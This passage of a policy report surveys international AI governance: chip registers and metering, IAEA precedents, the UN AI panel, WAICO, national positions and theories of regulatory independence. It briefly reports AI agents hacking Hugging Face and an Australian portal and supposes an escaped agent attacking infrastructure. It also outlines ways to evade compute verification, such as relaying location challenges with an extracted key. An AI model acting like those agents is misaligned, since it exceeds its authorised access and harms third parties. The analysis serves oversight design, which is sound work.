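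A register would be most reliable for new chips. It would miss many that companies had already sold, some of which would be hard to find. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Working together at half speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in less than five days.

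Software on the chip could help to locate it. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. According to a study that Ansari cites, a worldwide system would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a cheap device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

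Metering would let inspectors measure how much a chip has computed, wherever it is. H100 chips already contain counters that could do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A meter that could withstand a hostile government would need new hardware. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

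Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. In November 2024 they thought one version could be ready for testing in less than two years. In April 2026 Ansari still listed such processors among the technologies without a working prototype.

Some designers would go further and build in a switch that disables any chip without a current licence. The switch could stop a forbidden training run, but it could also shut down a country's hospitals or banks if they relied on those chips, so many governments would refuse to give anyone else that power.

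Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed, while the conditions that favour them may not last. Registers and meters are practical because so few factories make advanced chips. If manufacturing spreads, a state could obtain chips from a factory outside the system. Better methods of training across distant sites would also make cheating easier. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A group of 16 H100 chips, small enough to escape monitoring under the 2025 draft agreement, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups could do it in about 15 days if they worked together as efficiently as one large cluster. The agreement forbids this, but inspectors would have to find the groups to enforce the ban.

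### Iran and Syria

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Inspectors investigated and found that Iran had hidden nuclear material and enrichment work from them for many years. The Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

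In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and give inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) much wider access. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to reduce inspectors' access in 2021 and removed many of their cameras in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Afterwards the IAEA could not confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

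In September 2007, Israel bombed and destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour. When IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and Syria did not let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board referred the case to the Security Council over the objections of Russia and China, and the Council took no action.

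Routine inspections missed both sites because inspectors mostly went where the state had declared something to inspect. Once they gained access, their methods worked well, and in Syria a single visit produced telling evidence. AI inspectors could have a harder time, because a data centre that had completed a forbidden training run and erased its records might contain no trace as durable as a uranium particle.

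Since outsiders exposed both sites, an AI inspectorate should collect outside information from the start. Krawec considered this the easiest of the IAEA's methods to copy. The agency's database gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI that includes chip shipments, without asking any government or company for permission. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, though it would not prove a violation.

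The Iranian case also shows that the later steps can be slow. Three and a half years passed between the revelation about Natanz and the referral to the Security Council. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of almost 50 in that time. An AI agency would therefore need some power to act while diplomats were still negotiating. The 2025 draft agreement would let the head of its technical body tighten certain limits for 30 days without the council's prior approval.

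In both cases, the outcome of the referral depended on the great powers. The five permanent members of the Security Council agreed to punish Iran in 2006 but could not agree on Syria. An AI agency that relied on the Council could do even less about the United States and China, because both have vetoes. If one of them cheated, the other would have to respond on its own, for example by resuming training it had agreed to stop.

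### Is the nuclear comparison sound?

In June 2023, the London think tank Chatham House published *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*. Belfield identified three objections to the nuclear model in the wider debate: that governments disagree about the danger of AI, that AI is intangible software, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is itself a failure.

Belfield replied that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models would provide better evidence of the danger. This reply was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence has not led to agreement on what to do. The American president rejected global controls even after the attack on Hugging Face.

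Finished models are easy to copy, but training a frontier model requires a very large and conspicuous building. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training runs might need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors might therefore learn who was creating frontier models, but they would have far less control over who used them afterwards.

The IAEA failed seriously in Iran and Syria, but only a handful of states have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test. Chesterman attributed the small number both to inspections and to most states' decision not to build such weapons. It is hard to know how much the inspections contributed. A state that wanted frontier AI for its economy might also be less willing to hold back.

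Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and his colleagues described four levels of assurance that an AI audit could provide. At the highest level, auditors would visit at short notice, take sample chips apart and monitor a company continuously for signs of deception. According to Ansari, Brundage and his colleagues considered the highest levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. This is compatible with Ansari's view that inspections could begin now, since inspectors can already count chips in a cooperative company's data centre. Such inspections would not yet give a rival government much confidence that the company is hiding nothing.

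Krawec complained that critics usually reject the comparison as a whole without looking at particular tools. Her own results suggest that some tools would transfer well. Gomes similarly favoured a body that does a job like the IAEA's but is not identical to it.

The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on who submits to inspection. The IAEA applies its full safeguards to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The agency was "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race, according to its own official history, quoted by Chesterman. An AI agency built the same way would inspect countries that have no frontier developers and leave the United States and China largely uninspected.

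The US-Soviet arms treaties are a closer precedent for checks between two leading rivals. Soviet leaders long refused to admit foreign inspectors, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies. The two governments did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and China could also begin without inspectors, since infrared satellites can detect a large undeclared data centre by its heat. They would still need inspectors on site to learn what the chips were computing.

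## International AI bodies that exist, and who wants a new one

No international body created for AI can inspect a developer or order it to switch off a system. The European Commission can demand access to powerful models and take them off the EU market, but it acts for 27 states that already share laws and a court. Bodies that cover more countries advise governments, bring them together or coordinate their work. The table shows which of the five functions each body performs, from assessing the science to enforcing rules with penalties.

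| Body | Assesses the science | Sets standards | Verifies compliance | Licenses or penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Discusses them | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Encourages joint research | May coordinate them | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Yes, mainly how to test models | Works on shared testing methods | Some members test models, usually with the developer's consent | No |
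| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, for states that ratify | States report to one another | No |

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review existing research and publish a yearly report. Its 40 members serve until February 2029, in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates. The founding resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and it excludes UN employees. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly voted on the whole list in February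 2026.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the UN's AI panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports a result of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

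Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had a possible conflict of interest, with close links to Russian institutions and a role in running a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on a single list, Ukraine could not reject one member without rejecting the other 39.

The panel cannot regulate anyone, so the American objection does not fit its present powers well. When the panel presented its first report in July, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. But an official finding that a technology is dangerous can make later rules harder to resist, so a government that opposes such rules has a reason to oppose even an advisory panel.

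*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A supervisory body that included neither country would cover at most about a tenth of that computing power.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was open to all UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never joined international discussions of the subject, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

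Before the session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. The founders of a supervisory body might therefore have to offer poorer states practical help as well as protection, as the IAEA's founders did.

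The Dialogue's mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so its future beyond that is uncertain. The panel's members will serve for almost two years after that session.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and eight more joined soon afterwards. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping describing it as an answer to the call of the Global South. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members, but the United States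 and the EU countries are not.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is supposed to train people, encourage open-source software, match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and "align and coordinate" its members' rules and technical standards. This last task could give it some influence over standards. Its published functions do not give it the power to examine a model or enter a laboratory.

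It has two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat. According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the Council will need two-thirds of its members present. They will try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the number Chinese officials gave in November, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. No state has a veto, and the agreement reserves no seats for the most advanced countries, whereas the IAEA reserves some for them on its Board.

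The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Magliveras pointed out that two members would then form a quorum, and a single vote in favour could pass a decision if the other member abstained. China's legislature approved the agreement in November, the first of the 38 members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO will be much easier to start than the IAEA, which needed 18 ratifications, but it could begin work with only three members.

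Each member will pay an annual contribution based on the Universal Postal Union's fee classes, possibly adjusted for the member's level of development. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and the gift must not distort the organisation's purposes. Company donations may do little harm to an organisation that arranges training courses, but they would be much more serious for one that inspected its donors.

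Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. Some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also thought that few African states were involved, although ten of the 29 founders are African. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, asked whether WAICO would produce real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards by default, which nobody can answer until the Council has adopted some standards.

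Joining WAICO does not commit a state to China's side in every dispute. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa helped found WAICO and signed the Norwegian and Finnish call two months later. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of governments seeking to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI.

### National institutes and a European treaty

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes comes closest to verification, because some of its members test frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting in 2023. Nine countries and the European Union formed the network a year later.

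The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than bias and free speech. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new duties included resisting what the US government considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the name in Spanish.

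The new names describe a narrower and more technical job, which may help the network survive. A government that rejects global regulation can still want to know whether a model helps people make a virus, and it can compare testing methods with other governments without accepting their laws. But a shared method doesn't give an institute access to a model. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

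National governments have stronger powers if they choose to use them. By late July the US government had put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Foreign governments had no say in that decision, and several wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. An institute in Singapore or Kenya could not have imposed or lifted such a hold.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can also sign it. A state that ratifies it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their use, and must provide remedies for people whose rights they violate. The state must apply these principles to its own authorities, but it can choose how to deal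 with risks from private companies. It doesn't have to apply them to activities that protect its national security.

The parties to the convention will report their actions to a conference. Each must have a domestic oversight mechanism, but no international inspector will check the reports. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members. Magliveras wrote in the summer of 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join. Even if the convention takes effect, it will be better suited to a dispute over a biased welfare algorithm than to a model that can hack a power grid.

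Magliveras also noted that nobody at the UN was then discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Within a few months, governments issued three calls for something new.

### From Oslo and Helsinki to Bridgetown

In their call of 21 September, Norway and Finland asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, report serious incidents to one another and help every region obtain the expertise to evaluate AI. Only their third request concerned a new institution. They asked UN member states to "explore creating" one while building on existing mechanisms.

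Under that wording, a government can study the idea and reject it. The text also does not specify who would sit on the governing board or who would pay. The vagueness probably helped Norway and Finland collect signatures from governments as different as Germany's, Kenya's and Türkiye's. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text with 22 signatories, including Finland's president and prime minister, and left it open for others to sign. France, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil were not on that first list.

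More states voted for the panel than have signed the call, but the comparison is rough because only the panel was put to a vote of all General Assembly members. The difference is consistent with Ho and colleagues' expectation that agreement becomes harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held his own meeting on 9 November and obtained commitments from companies as well as governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and its text cites the Norwegian and Finnish call among the efforts it builds on. ABC Color described the commitments in more detail:

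- Governments, developers and researchers would test for malicious use and loss of control, and publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
- They would strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers would disclose what they know about their models' abilities and risks, help independent experts to evaluate them, and make sure they can interrupt them.
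- Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The first six countries to sign Macron's Paris Call were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) listed ten companies that had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to dpa-AFX.

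The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The signatories did not agree on a shared limit to the risks a model may pose, and the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed. The commitment on interrupting models also depends on developers noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI did not know in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so nobody would have thought to stop them. The promise to help outside evaluators might have been more useful, if they had examined the barriers between the agents before the test began.

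Voluntary promises can gain some force later. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. If a large group of countries required this, they would have much more leverage than Australia has alone, even over developers whose own governments had refused to sign.

Guterres made the most urgent appeal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. UA.News reported that he wanted it to include common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum requirements for transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models.

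By the close of the summit, the request had weakened, and Guterres announced a call for states to "begin discussions" on a framework. States could do that without completing one within a year, or at all. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit was meant to find principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not to produce a treaty or binding rules. Guterres did not specify who would provide the oversight, which could come from a new agency, the existing national institutes, or government-approved private evaluators.

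He also has little time left to pursue it, because his term ends in December. He plans to recommend the subject to his successor, but the new Secretary-General can set other priorities.

The Bridgetown meeting showed why smaller states might want an international body. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She wanted to hold the laboratory that built the model accountable, and agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Barbados could block access within its borders, but it could not make a foreign laboratory stop the agent at its source. An international body could do that only if the laboratory's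 government had given the body that authority.

### What AI companies asked the Security Council for

On 23 September France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face gave evidence. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Arab News. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted a fast system for classifying and reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly discovered weaknesses, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. All of this would fit within the first two functions, but it could also happen in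 the US-led forum that Altman had proposed earlier.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. These systems would serve the third function, but he did not ask the Council to assign it to a new agency.

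Less than two weeks earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development but warning that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two positions are consistent if someone can verify that Chinese developers are slowing down too.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face thought the greatest danger was powerful AI that only a few companies or countries possess, and he wanted open-source tools to spread its benefits and control more widely. He suggested that companies should have to share complete records of what their agents do. These records would help investigators reconstruct an attack like the one on his company, but they could also contain private data or show other attackers a useful method.

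Not everyone in the industry shares Altman's and Amodei's views. Jensen Huang, who headed the chip company Nvidia until November, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have favoured faster development. Support from two leading developers makes common standards easier to introduce, but it raises the question of how independent of them the resulting body would be.

### Why the United States objects

One reason the American government has given for opposing a global institution is sovereignty, which its delegate invoked when voting against the UN panel. On this view, technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition are a matter for national governments. Another reason is competition with China. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" while the United States was ahead of China.

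Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the third reason to the Security Council the next day. He argued that concern about losing control of AI did not justify pausing its development or placing it under a new global structure, and that America's allies should share in the benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A rule that delays a dangerous model can also delay a new medicine, and people in countries without AI companies may lose as much from the delay as Americans do.

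At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, Trump said AI had some bad aspects that called for great care, but that the United States would not let "globalist" regulation suffocate it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He told the General Assembly that his government would monitor AI through the Department of Justice. In September he brought together leading technology executives, who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described their agreement as mainly self-regulation.

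A voluntary code is quick to write and easy to revise, and it avoids negotiations with nearly 200 governments. Companies may also be more open with a government that isn't looking for grounds to punish them. But a code among US companies does not bind Chinese developers, and the Australian government could not use it to question OpenAI about the Medicare breach. A company under pressure from a competitor can also stop following it.

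The United States accepts a good deal of international cooperation on AI. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring growth through AI, and by then 24 governments and organisations had signed up to Pax Silica. But Washington rejects an institution that could constrain American developers. It might therefore consent more easily to a body that shared test results or warnings than to one that issued rules. Its vote against the UN panel shows, however, that even an advisory body can fail to get American consent if the United States suspects that rules will follow.

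### China's position, and a line to Washington

China speaks more favourably of international governance. It has called for the UN to play a central part, and at the November summit Xi urged closer coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control. In the debate on the UN panel, China's delegate asked the panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". WAICO also emphasises capacity-building.

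However, China has not offered to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. It signed neither the Norwegian and Finnish call nor the Paris Call, and it has objected to measures that might prevent its companies from catching up with American ones. That fear is reasonable for a country in second place, because a limit on training would preserve the leader's advantage. American opposition is therefore only one of the obstacles to a supervisory body. Even if the United States changed its mind, China would probably still want limits on what inspectors could see and some assurance that the rules would not lock in America's lead.

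The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. They discussed a dialogue on AI in May, when Trump visited Beijing. On 20 September Bessent announced the dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. At their summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House fact sheet uses "super intelligence" throughout instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

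Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear what counts as serious. An agent that hacked into a statistics portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, might not threaten national security, but the same agent in a military network would. If each government decides for itself, the one whose company caused the incident will be tempted to treat it as minor.

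The channel performs none of the five functions, since a warning contains only what the sender chooses to reveal. But if an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, an early message could persuade Chinese officials that the United States had not intended the attack. They would have to believe the message, and there is little trust between the two countries. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

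Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards for safe development. Prime Minister Andy Burnham repeated the plan at the Paris meeting and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute.

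The G20 is attractive for this purpose because the United States and China both belong to it. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so Britain would not have to wait for ratifications. The Financial Action Task Force began in a similarly informal way.

But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need the agreement of governments that want very different things. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, although she supported closer cooperation on assessing their risks. The United States might accept common testing methods, since its institute already tests models with the companies' consent. It would be much less likely to accept a common limit for models, or an outside body with the power to decide whether an American model had exceeded it.

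## What political independence means

A government that asks for an independent AI supervisor may want one that Washington cannot instruct, one that OpenAI cannot sway, or one whose scientists can publish without asking permission. A body can have one of these properties without the others, so a clear description of its independence has to specify who is independent, from whom, and in what respect.

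Political independence can apply to the head of the organisation, its permanent staff, the outside experts who advise it, or its findings. At the IAEA, inspectors must not take instructions from any government, but the Board that decides whether a state has broken its obligations is made up of governments' delegates. Their job is to represent their states, so nobody expects them to be independent.

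Political independence could mean independence from one powerful state, from the members acting together, from companies, or from the state that hosts the headquarters, which can refuse visas to foreign staff. Complete independence from the members acting together would be undesirable. They write the body's mandate and approve its budget, and without those powers nobody could correct the body when it went wrong. Their influence becomes a threat when they use it to change a particular finding instead of the general rules.

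A supervisory body can be independent in some stages of its work but not in others. These stages are setting the agenda, gathering evidence, drawing conclusions, publishing them and imposing penalties. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. Interference with the agenda is especially hard to notice because an inspection that never happens leaves no report to question.

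A supervisory body is politically independent in a given task if the people responsible can form their own judgment from the evidence and the mandate, and act on it, without yielding to outside pressure. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a study of regulators, also requires both abilities. An inspector is not independent if she adopts her government's opinion without question, or if she finds a violation but cannot report it.

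### What independence does not guarantee

A director might distrust Chinese developers and demand more proof of safety from them than from American ones. If nobody told her to do this, she is independent but not impartial. A panel of retired judges with lifetime appointments might be independent and impartial but lack the expertise to tell whether a test of a model is sound.

Accountability means having to explain decisions and answer for mistakes. An agency can submit its accounts and methods to a yearly review and still be independent in its findings, as long as the reviewers cannot rewrite those findings. Keeping its methods secret would make the agency less accountable without making its findings more independent.

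Political independence is different from legitimacy, which is a widely accepted right to decide. The UN General Assembly has considerable legitimacy, although its delegates normally vote as their governments instruct. A private laboratory with a large endowment could publish a warning that every government disliked, but few people would accept its right to set limits for the world.

### Independence on paper and in practice

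Formal independence is the protection from outside instruction that a body's founding rules give it. Actual independence is how far the body reaches its findings and decisions without yielding to outside pressure.

The best-known formal guarantee is Article 100 of the UN Charter. Under it, the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority. Each member state undertakes in return "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The IAEA Statute contains a similar pair of duties.

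The ban on instructions is broad enough to cover companies, but only states promise to respect it. The article also protects only the Secretary-General and the staff. The experts on the UN's AI panel are not staff, so they have to rely on the panel's own rules for protection. Some pressure also works without any instruction. A director who hopes for a second term may soften a report about a powerful member before anyone has complained.

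Practice can also depart openly from the rules. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political economist Ranjit Lall, describes an example at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's agency for farming and food supply. Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general drafts the budget and proposes action, and member states can decide most matters by majority vote. A senior official told Lall that member states do not act as the rules prescribe. In practice, committees of state delegates propose the main programmes, and the members almost always decide by consensus.

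A lack of open conflict between a regulator and politicians is weak evidence that the regulator is independent. *The third force?*, a study of regulators in four European countries between 1990 and 2001, found that elected politicians did not use their powers to appoint party politicians, force regulators out early, reverse decisions or cut budgets. The regulators may have been independent, or the politicians may have controlled them in less visible ways. An AI supervisor that never upset its largest member would raise the same doubt. One useful test is whether the supervisor would have reached the same conclusion if the same evidence had concerned a model from a weaker country.

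### Why states create bodies that can act against them

Political scientists often explain the relationship between states and international organisations with principal–agent theory. A principal, such as a client, delegates a task to an agent, such as a lawyer. The agent usually knows more about the task and may have its own aims. Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, cites Hawkins and colleagues (2006) as an example of this approach. They argued that an international organisation's capacity to act comes from agents within it, such as the secretariat, that partly escape the states' control.

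States have several reasons to delegate. A hundred governments can share one team of specialists instead of each hiring its own. An outsider can settle disputes that the parties cannot settle themselves. A state can make its promises more believable by letting somebody else check them, which is the main reason verification appeals to rivals in an AI race.

States keep control of the body by writing its mandate, choosing its head, demanding reports, setting its budget and reserving the largest decisions for a governing board. But close control is expensive, because a government that wanted to check every evaluation of a frontier model would have to hire its own experts, which it had hoped to avoid.

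An international body can act against one of its creators because it answers to them as a group. Suppose a board has 35 voting members, and 12 of them oppose a finding. If the board adopts findings by consensus, any one of the 12 can block it. If a majority is enough, the finding passes by 23 votes to 12. If findings stand unless two-thirds of the board votes to overturn them, the opponents need 24 votes and have only 12. This kind of independence can exist in practice. According to Lall, officials at the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, pushed through projects in Soviet allies such as Cuba and Vietnam during the Cold War, despite informal opposition from the United States, historically the WFP's largest donor.

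*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that international officials often help states design new organisations, and can gain discretion in this work even when they openly oppose what the states want. UN officials might therefore have more influence over the design of an AI body than its future members intend.

Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, argues that states are a greater danger to an international organisation's performance than its own officials are. Much of the literature focuses on officials who, for example, enlarge their budgets or pursue their own causes, which implies that an organisation should perform better under tight control. Lall points instead to what he calls the "Jekyll and Hyde problem". States found an organisation to pursue a common interest, but when circumstances change they try to use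 it for national ends. A government might sincerely support a capability threshold while its own companies are far below it, then press the supervisor for an exemption once one of them is about to cross it.

### Measuring independence

*The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) identifies design features that make a political institution independent and uses them to score the formal independence of a set of regional integration arrangements. According to Gehring, the measure has six components. Four concern agents inside the organisation who do not represent states, such as a secretariat. The other two concern the bodies in which states sit: whether they can decide by vote instead of unanimously, and whether subsidiary bodies can take decisions without the highest-level assembly.

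The IAEA would probably do well on the last two because of its Board. China's new organisation, WAICO, can also decide by vote, but it has no smaller board.

Gehring thinks that rules like these matter even where the secretariat is tiny. If states must consult an expert committee, apply criteria fixed in advance and accept majority decisions, the result can differ from the one they would have reached by bargaining. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop did comparable work on 175 national regulators, treating formal independence as a hidden trait that researchers have to infer from many legal provisions.

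These measures describe the rules. To find out whether practice matters more, Lall studied 54 international institutions, most of which work on development, health or humanitarian aid. He measured performance with ratings published between 2008 and 2018 by the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden and by a network of 18 donor countries. The ratings cover results as well as the management of money, strategy and knowledge. He had 293 observations, each of one institution in one year.

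To measure actual independence, which he calls de facto policy autonomy, Lall surveyed senior officials at all 54 institutions. He asked whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and how that body makes decisions in practice. He also used the institutions' accounts to calculate how much of their money came from sources other than states. He then scored the formal rules on the same points. The averages for four of them show how far practice departs from the rules.

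| | Formal rules | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose policies (yes = 1, no = 0) | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Staff draft the budget (yes = 1, no = 0) | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Staff set the governing body's agenda (yes = 1, no = 0) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Voting (majority = 1, supermajority = 0.5, unanimity = 0) | 0.60 | 0.25 |

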